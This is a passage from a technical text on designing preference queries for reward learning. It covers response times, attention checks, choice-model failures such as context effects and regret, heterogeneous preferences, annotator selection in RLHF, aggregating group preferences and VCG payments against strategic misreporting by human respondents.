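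### Response times as a measure of preference strength

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so their decision times can help estimate how strong their preferences are. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology, evidence for the better option accumulates at a rate proportional to the utility difference, with random fluctuations. The person chooses when the evidence for either option reaches a threshold. The model gives the same choice probabilities as the logit model, but it also predicts the decision time.

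If the threshold is known, the choice and the time together give $\tanh(u/2)/(2u)$ of information about $u$, compared with $p(1-p)$ from the choice alone.

| Utility difference $u$ | Choice alone | Choice and time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.099 |

Response times add a lot of information when the choice is predictable, but none when the options are exactly tied. If everyone prefers a fast and careful trajectory to a slow and careless one, the choice itself reveals little, but a quick answer shows that the preference is strong. Easy queries could therefore be informative if response times are recorded.

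Response time also includes reading, watching clips and interruptions, and some people are faster than others. A long response time may also mean that someone considered more features. *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* (Dellaert, Donkers and van Soest) found that difficulty and individual decision times affected how people decided, which weights the model estimated and the amount of error. An analyst should therefore compare each person's times with that person's own average and check that the times improve predictions of new choices.

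### Obvious queries as attention checks

An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Asking people to choose between the two reveals little about their weights, but it can identify those who aren't paying attention. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* (2025) included one such query in its survey in addition to the 12 from the design.

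Failing a single attention check is weak evidence of inattention if the utility difference between the options is moderate. In the robot example, where the difference is 3, an attentive respondent picks the slow and careless trajectory over the fast and careful one 5% of the time, and someone who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. If 10% of people click at random, someone who fails the check has only a 54% chance of being one of them. That chance rises to 89% with a utility difference of 5, so a good check should be as obvious as possible, although half of the people who click at random will still pass it.

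Removing everyone who fails a dominated query also removes some attentive people who made a mistake, which makes people's answers look more consistent than they were. *Preferences for genetic interventions for SCA and Huntington's disease* (2024) checked how its results changed without the dominated query in the analysis. Analysts can similarly estimate the weights with and without the people who failed and report both results.

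### When people don't follow the logit model

So far, difficulty has only changed the amount of response error. It may also change the rule people use to choose, in which case no value of $c$ makes the model correct.

**Context effects** occur when adding an option changes the preference between two others. Suppose a careful trajectory and a fast one are tied, and the designer adds a third that is as slow as the careful one but somewhat less careful. If its utility is 1 lower, the logit model predicts shares of 42%, 42% and 16%. Under this model, a new option always reduces the shares of the others, but in the attraction effect, the careful trajectory looks better next to the inferior one, and its share can rise above the original 50%. In the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mostly from the option it resembles. In the compromise effect, people favour an option because it lies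 between two extremes.

Trueblood et al. (*Not Just for Consumers*, 2013) found all three effects in a simple perceptual task, so the effects are not limited to judgements about value. Hasan and Trueblood point out that the effects also disappear or reverse under some conditions, which makes them hard to correct for. Two-option queries avoid these effects within a query because they have no third option.

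**Deciding on one feature** makes an answer uninformative about the others. If the robot's owner looks only at care, only queries in which both options are equally careful reveal anything about speed. In a 15-query design by Kessels and colleagues, one feature was constant in only two queries. They note that two would be too few to estimate the remaining weights if that feature decided the other 13, and recommend giving different people different sets of queries. The designer also needs to know whether the owner cares so little about speed or just wants to finish the queries quickly. Offering a much larger gain in speed, or varying fewer features at a time, can help the designer tell which.

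**Judging by regret** is a particular problem for trajectories. The usual model compares the rewards that two clips contain. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. For a predictable environment, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(\text{start}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big],$$

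where $r_t$ is the reward at each step and $V^*$ is the highest total reward still obtainable from a given situation.

Suppose the robot loses one point per second until the table is clear, and two ten-second clips both start when it needs 20 more seconds of efficient work. In one clip it works efficiently and ends 10 seconds from finishing. In the other it wanders and still needs 20 seconds at the end. The rewards in each clip sum to −10, so the usual model predicts an even choice. The clips' regrets are 0 and 10, so people who judge by regret will nearly always pick the efficient one. An analyst who assumes people compare summed rewards might infer from this choice that the owner rewards moving towards the plates, although the owner only wants a clear table.

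Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and that the reward functions they learned using regret led to behaviour that better matched people's preferences. But regret takes more computation, because calculating it for a candidate reward function requires finding the best possible behaviour under that function.

### How adaptive queries can magnify the error

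An adaptive program uses its model both to interpret answers and to choose the next query. If the model is wrong, the program may never make the queries that would reveal the error. This problem is separate from the bias that adaptive selection can cause even when the model is right.

Suppose the owner always picks the more careful trajectory and considers speed only when both are equally careful. The polyhedral method starts with one unit of speed against one unit of care and offers more speed each time the owner picks the careful option. After ten answers, it puts the weight on speed below a thousandth of the total. A model with response error and weights on this scale would predict an almost even choice between a fast and a slow trajectory with equal care, although the owner would always pick the fast one. All ten queries traded speed against care, so the answers contain no evidence against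 the method's model.

The same problem arises with regret in the two ten-second clips. If the program represents each clip by its length in seconds, the difference vector is zero and so is the calculated information. The program would never select this pair for a query, although the answer would contradict the assumption that people add up rewards.

People found queries chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal, but information gain depends just as much on the assumed choice model. A few random queries can test that model without depending on it. In the example of the owner who considers care first, five random pairs of trajectories with equal care would be enough. If the owner picked the faster trajectory every time, the model would have given this outcome a probability of only 3%.

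Less extreme errors take more answers to detect. If the model's expected accuracy on random queries is 80% but its actual accuracy is 65%, about 50 random queries (three each for 17 people) give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Everyone should get some of the same queries, because adaptive programs otherwise give each person a different set. Louviere et al., in the *Journal of Choice Modelling*, warn that differences between sets can look like differences in sensitivity to price or other features.

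Repeating a query later in the questionnaire helps to find the cause of poor predictions. If someone picks one option with a probability of 73%, two independent answers agree 61% of the time. Someone who always follows the same shortcut gives the same answer each time, even if the model predicts it badly. Low agreement suggests response error, while high agreement with poor predictions suggests that the model assumes the wrong choice rule, provided that people don't remember their earlier answers.

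## Designing queries for people whose preferences differ

The designs so far mostly assume that one set of weights describes every respondent. Suppose instead that two kinds of people own the table-clearing robot. Half are hurried, with a weight of 4 on speed and 1 on care, and half are cautious, with a weight of 1 on speed and 4 on care. An analyst who doesn't know this pools all the answers and fits a single logit model.

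| Query | Hurried owners pick A | Cautious owners pick A | All owners | Log odds for all owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5 |

The analyst estimates a weight of 1.79 for both features from the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 2.5 for both from (1, 1) and (1, −1). The estimates therefore depend on the queries, and neither describes any owner. Both imply that people are indifferent between a fast but careless run and a slow but careful one, although every owner strongly prefers one of them. The model treats the owners' disagreement as response error.

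A design based on the average weights has the same problem. At weights of 2.5 and 2.5, the query (1, −1) is a tie and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, but for every actual owner $p(1-p)$ is 0.045. If speed and care come in degrees, the designer may double both differences in this query, because that quadruples the information at the average weights. But for every actual owner, doubling them raises the utility difference from 3 to 6 and reduces the information by 78%.

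### Classes, distributions and individual estimates

A latent class model assumes that there are a few groups, each with its own weights $w_c$ and its own share $\pi_c$ of the population. The probability of all the answers from one person is

$$\sum_c \pi_c \prod_n P(y_n \mid x_n, w_c).$$

The analyst estimates the shares and weights from everyone's answers together, so each person only has to give enough answers to show which class they belong to. If an owner picks the fast trajectory in (1, −1), the odds that the owner is hurried rise from even to 20 to 1, and a second such answer raises them to 400 to 1. One or two answers per person can therefore be enough if the classes are far apart and the query separates them. The query (1, 1) doesn't separate them, because both classes answer it the same way.

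Mixed logit replaces the classes with a continuous distribution, usually normal, with a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\tau_k$ for each weight, so the sum over classes becomes an integral over all possible weights. Sándor and Wedel, in *Profile Construction in Experimental Choice Designs for Mixed Logit Models*, note that latent classes fit well with theories of market segmentation, but that critics consider them inadequate when preferences vary continuously.

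An analyst who only wants the mean and spread of the weights doesn't need a good estimate for any individual, but getting at least two answers from each person helps a lot. If everyone answers the query (1, −1) once, an even split could come from two opposed groups or from indifferent people. If everyone answers it twice, each person's two answers agree 91% of the time with opposed groups and 50% of the time with indifferent people.

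Hierarchical Bayes, which earlier sections used to analyze adaptive surveys, estimates the population distribution and each person's weights together. *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* applied this approach to questionnaires too short to estimate each person's weights separately. For a single weight, the estimate is roughly a compromise between the person's own answers and the population mean:

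$$\hat w_{\text{person}} \approx \frac{m\,\tau^2}{m\,\tau^2 + s^2}\,\hat w_{\text{own}} + \frac{s^2}{m\,\tau^2 + s^2}\,\mu ,$$

where $m$ is the number of answers and $s^2$ is the variance of an estimate from one answer, the inverse of its information. If $\tau$ is 1 and each answer has an information of 0.2, $s^2$ is 5. After five answers the estimate lies halfway between the two, and after 20 answers the person's own data count for 80%. The method works even with fewer answers than weights, but the estimates then depend mostly on other people.

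This is a disadvantage if the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. A normal distribution fitted to the robot's owners is centred at (2.5, 2.5), where there are no owners, and pulls every individual estimate towards that point. After a hurried owner picks the fast trajectory in (1, −1), the normal model estimates the owner's utility difference at 2.1 and the two-class model at 2.7, while the true value is 3. A mixture of several normal distributions can represent such clusters. However, according to *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen et al., 2017), it may not pull individual estimates strongly enough towards the rest of the population to be accurate, and it is hard to interpret when the clusters overlap.

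### Information about the mean and the spread

With mixed logit, the information matrix covers $2K$ unknowns, the means and the standard deviations. Suppose for now that each answer comes from a different person. If $\bar p$ is the share of the population that picks option A and $g$ is the list of its derivatives with respect to the $2K$ unknowns, one answer has the information matrix

$$\frac{g\,g^\top}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} .$$

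The entries of $g$ for the means are $E[p(1-p)]\,x_k$, and those for the standard deviations are $E[p(1-p)\,z_k]\,x_k$, where $z_k$ is how many standard deviations a person's weight lies above the mean. If the options are tied at the mean weights, the entries for the standard deviations are zero because the contributions from people above and below the mean cancel. Answers to such queries give no information about the spread of the weights unless the analyst knows which answers came from the same person.

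Sándor and Wedel searched for designs that minimize the D-error for all $2K$ unknowns. Across their simulated conditions, these designs needed on average 35% fewer respondents than standard logit designs when queries had two options, and 51% fewer when queries had three. The assumed spread didn't have to be exact. When the true standard deviations were 0.2, the average saving was 35% if the designer assumed 0.2 and 28% if the designer assumed 1.

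However, these calculations treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people. Bliemer and Rose (2008), in *Construction of experimental designs for mixed logit models allowing for correlation*, derived the information matrix for answers linked by coming from the same person. Unlike the simpler matrix, this one depends on the answers themselves, so their program has to simulate a sample of 500 respondents. They optimized three designs of 15 two-option queries, each for a different model, and compared the designs' D-errors under the model with linked answers.

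| Design optimized for | D-error with linked answers | Time to evaluate 100,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 0.249 | 43 seconds |
| Mixed logit, independent answers | 0.278 | 19 minutes |
| Mixed logit, linked answers | 0.248 | 67 hours |

The ordinary logit design was almost as good as the best one, while the mixed logit design for independent answers was 12% worse. Sándor and Wedel's savings may therefore not apply to surveys in which everyone answers many queries. But in this example only two of the four weights varied between people, and only slightly. In a second example, where all three weights varied, the ordinary logit design had a 20% higher D-error than the best design.

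Linking each person's answers matters far more in the analysis than in the design. Bliemer and Rose calculate that, with the best design for each model, all the estimates reach significance with 40 respondents if the analyst links each person's answers, but require 1,387 if the analyst treats the answers as independent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the standard deviations.

A fully Bayesian mixed logit design also averages over uncertainty about the spread of preferences. In *Efficient Conjoint Choice Designs in the Presence of Respondent Heterogeneity*, Yu, Goos and Vandebroek (2009) found that semi-Bayesian designs, which skip this step and so take less computation, gave only slightly less accurate estimates in most cases.

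### Giving people different queries

Suppose the designer of the robot study can ask each owner two queries. At the average weights of 2.5 and 2.5, the set (1, −1) with (1, 0) and the set (1, −1) with (0, 1) are equally good. The first is also the best set for estimating the weights of cautious owners, but for hurried owners its D-efficiency is 30% relative to their best set. If the designer gives each set to a random half of the owners, the D-efficiency is 80% for both groups, and the designer doesn't have to know who belongs to which group.

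The savings that Sándor and Wedel found with several sets of queries, described earlier for three features with three levels, grew with the number of features and levels. For five features with four levels each, using several sets instead of one Bayesian design cut the number of respondents needed by between 10% and over 90%, depending on how good the prior was. In one of their examples, with the number of respondents held constant, the average D-error fell from 0.437 with one set to 0.217 with two and 0.167 with five. The second set made a large difference because a single set had only 18 queries for estimating 15 weights.

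Sándor and Wedel (2005), in *Heterogeneous conjoint choice designs*, extended the idea to mixed logit and again found substantial gains from a small number of sets. A decade later, *Construction of Heterogeneous Conjoint Choice Designs* still described the amount of computation required as a significant obstacle to wider use.

### More people or more queries per person

A budget of 600 answers could pay for 300 people who answer two queries each or for ten people who answer 60. To compare such plans, take one weight with a standard deviation of 1 across the population and an information of 0.2 per answer, as in the hierarchical Bayes example. With $N$ people and $m$ answers each, the variance of the estimated population mean is approximately

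$$\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{s^2}{Nm} .$$

The first term shrinks only with more people, because more answers from one person give no information about anyone else. The second term depends only on the total number of answers. The variance of the estimate of $\tau^2$ is approximately $2(\tau^2 + s^2/m)^2/N$.

| People | Answers per person | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of $\tau^2$ | Typical error for one person |
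|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 120 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

To estimate the mean preference, the designer should ask as many people as possible. To estimate how much preferences vary between people, the best number of answers per person is $s^2/\tau^2$, here five, so the more people differ, the fewer answers each should give. To estimate each individual's preferences, the designer needs many answers from each person. The figures are rough, especially in the first row, because they are calculated as if choices were measurements with normally distributed errors.

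Recruiting and instructing people also costs money. If each new person costs as much as $r$ answers, the most precise estimate of the mean comes from $\sqrt{r\,s^2/\tau^2}$ answers per person. That is five answers each if $r$ is 5 and ten if $r$ is 20. Fatigue would lower these numbers.

### Learning one person's reward function

To learn a personal reward model, the program can use the population distribution as a prior for a new user and then adapt the queries to that user's answers. *Fast algorithms to generate individualized designs for the mixed logit choice model* (Akinc, Crabbe and Vandebroek) compares four rules for selecting such queries. One minimizes the D-error averaged over the current belief about the person's weights. The other three measure how much an answer is expected to change this belief, and one of them is the information gain used in preference-based reinforcement learning.

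In simulations with 50 people and 15 queries each, the four rules gave equally accurate estimates in three of four scenarios. In the fourth, one of the rules based on changes in belief was more accurate than the rest. The D-error rule has to compute many determinants, so it took 1.8 to 36 seconds to select a query, compared with 0.07 to 2 seconds for the others. All four rules started with the true population distribution as their prior, an advantage that real programs don't have.

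ED-PBRL, the method that learns a user's taste in images, starts without predictions about the user's choices, but answers from earlier users could provide them. In the robot example, a program given the two groups can ask a new owner the query (1, −1) and estimate both weights well from that one answer. The estimate would be wrong for an owner who belongs to neither group, so the program should ask a few more queries before relying on it.

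### Choosing whom to ask

Someone who wants a single reward function can also choose which annotator answers each query. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) selects the annotator and the query together. In its model, all annotators have the same weights but differ in how consistently they answer, and each may be more consistent on some topics than others. A factor $c$ for each annotator and topic multiplies the weights, as a query's difficulty did in the previous section, so the information in an answer is again $c^2p(1-p)\,xx^\top$. The method picks the annotator and query that together increase the determinant the most.

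Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. The table shows why with values of $c^2p(1-p)$ for two pairs of responses.

| Annotator's consistency $c$ | Close pair ($w \cdot x = 0.5$) | Clear-cut pair ($w \cdot x = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.010 |

The most consistent annotator is by far the best choice for the close pair. For the clear-cut pair, this annotator almost always gives the expected answer, so a less consistent one provides more information about the size of the difference. The best value of $c$ makes $c\,w \cdot x$ equal to 2.4, the ideal utility difference for a single weight.

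Liu and colleagues conclude that lawyers shouldn't be the only people to judge answers to legal questions, because people from other fields can add valuable insights. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. In the model, people from other fields differ from lawyers only in making more mistakes, which are sometimes informative.

They tested the method in a simulation and on PRISM, a dataset that records which annotator gave each judgement. For PRISM, they sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated the factors $c$ before selecting any queries. The last column gives the average human score of the responses that the learned reward model picked.

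| Selected by the program | Estimation error in the simulation | Human score on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 |
| Only pairs | 1.48 | 68.4 |
| Only annotators | 2.16 | 69.3 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 |

In the simulation, choosing the pairs helped more than choosing the annotators. On PRISM, choosing only the pairs did worse than random selection, and most of the improvement came from choosing the annotators. The total gain over random selection was one point with batches of 50 queries and half a point with batches of 100.

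Assuming shared weights is risky when people really disagree. Suppose most annotators are cautious and a few are hurried. In queries like (1, −1), the hurried ones nearly always contradict the shared reward function. The model can't represent different weights, so it fits their answers as noise and sets their $c$ close to zero. The program then stops asking them because their answers seem to contain no information. A designer can guard against this by fitting separate weights for groups of annotators before estimating their consistency, and by reserving some queries for every group.

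### One reward function for a group

A program that serves many people at once may need a single reward function, but good estimates of each person's weights don't determine what that function should be. Suppose 60% of the owners have weights of 2 for speed and 1 for care, the other 40% have weights of 1 and 4, and they all share one robot that works either fast or carefully. Most owners prefer fast work, so it would win a vote. But they prefer it by only 1 unit of utility, while the minority prefers careful work by 3, so careful work has the higher average utility.

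Collecting more answers would make the estimates of these preferences more precise, but it would not show which rule is right. Averaging utilities also requires a unit that is comparable across people, which choices do not provide. If the minority's estimated difference is larger only because their answers contain less random error, and both groups feel equally strongly, fast work wins under either rule.

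The rule for combining preferences also affects the design. Averaging requires only the population mean, so the designer should ask many people a few queries each. Voting requires knowing which option each person prefers, so response error can change the result. If every owner answers (1, −1) once, only 46% pick the fast trajectory, although 60% prefer it. If everyone answers five times and the analyst counts each person's more frequent choice, the fast trajectory gets 53%.

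*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) directly estimates what share of a group would choose each of seven options. A long list is tiring, so each query shows only some of the options. The method scores each query by multiplying its information gain by the estimated probability that a person will answer it.

In a simulation with 100 queries, this rule had a squared error of 0.0119, compared with 0.0130 for random queries and 0.0152 for information gain alone, which does not account for the risk that people skip a query. The improvement over random selection is about 9%, but the example was small and had no real respondents.

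Fukuda and Inoue assume that the whole group chooses like one person who follows the logit model. A mixed population generally doesn't follow that model, even if each member does. Half of the robot's original owners are hurried and half are cautious, so as a group they split evenly between a fast and a careful trajectory. If the designer adds a second, equally fast trajectory, the group model predicts that each option will get a third of the choices. But the two fast trajectories split the hurried owners' choices, and the careful one gets 47%. The estimated shares therefore depend on which options appeared together.

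### When respondents gain from misreporting

People who know that their answers will influence a shared decision may exaggerate. Suppose three flatmates share the robot. One would pay $3 for fast work, and the other two would each pay $2 for careful work. Careful work has the higher total value, but the first flatmate can change the decision by acting as if fast work were worth $5.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism removes this incentive by charging people for the loss their influence causes others. If the first flatmate exaggerates and gets fast work, the others lose $4 in total. The first flatmate then has to pay $4 for something worth only $3 to them, so they do better by being honest.

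Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, combine these payments with preference queries. Their main application is an electricity grid that asks households to shift their consumption. Households find it hard to put a price on a later laundry cycle but can say which of two schedules they prefer. The program works in four steps:

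1. Select queries for each household with a D-optimal design.
2. Estimate each household's costs from its own answers by maximum likelihood.
3. Choose the schedule with the lowest total estimated cost.
4. Calculate the VCG payments from the estimated costs.

Because the estimates contain errors, a household may still gain by lying. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this gain is no larger than a bound on the estimation error, so an efficient design also reduces the incentive to lie. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ with $m$ queries per household, so four times as many queries roughly halve it.

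The mechanism needs everyone's costs in money, so Landolt and colleagues assume that each household's level of response error is known. Otherwise, a household that answers more consistently would seem to have higher costs. A designer could instead include different payments in the options. The answers would then show how much money offsets a less convenient schedule, and that amount doesn't depend on response error.
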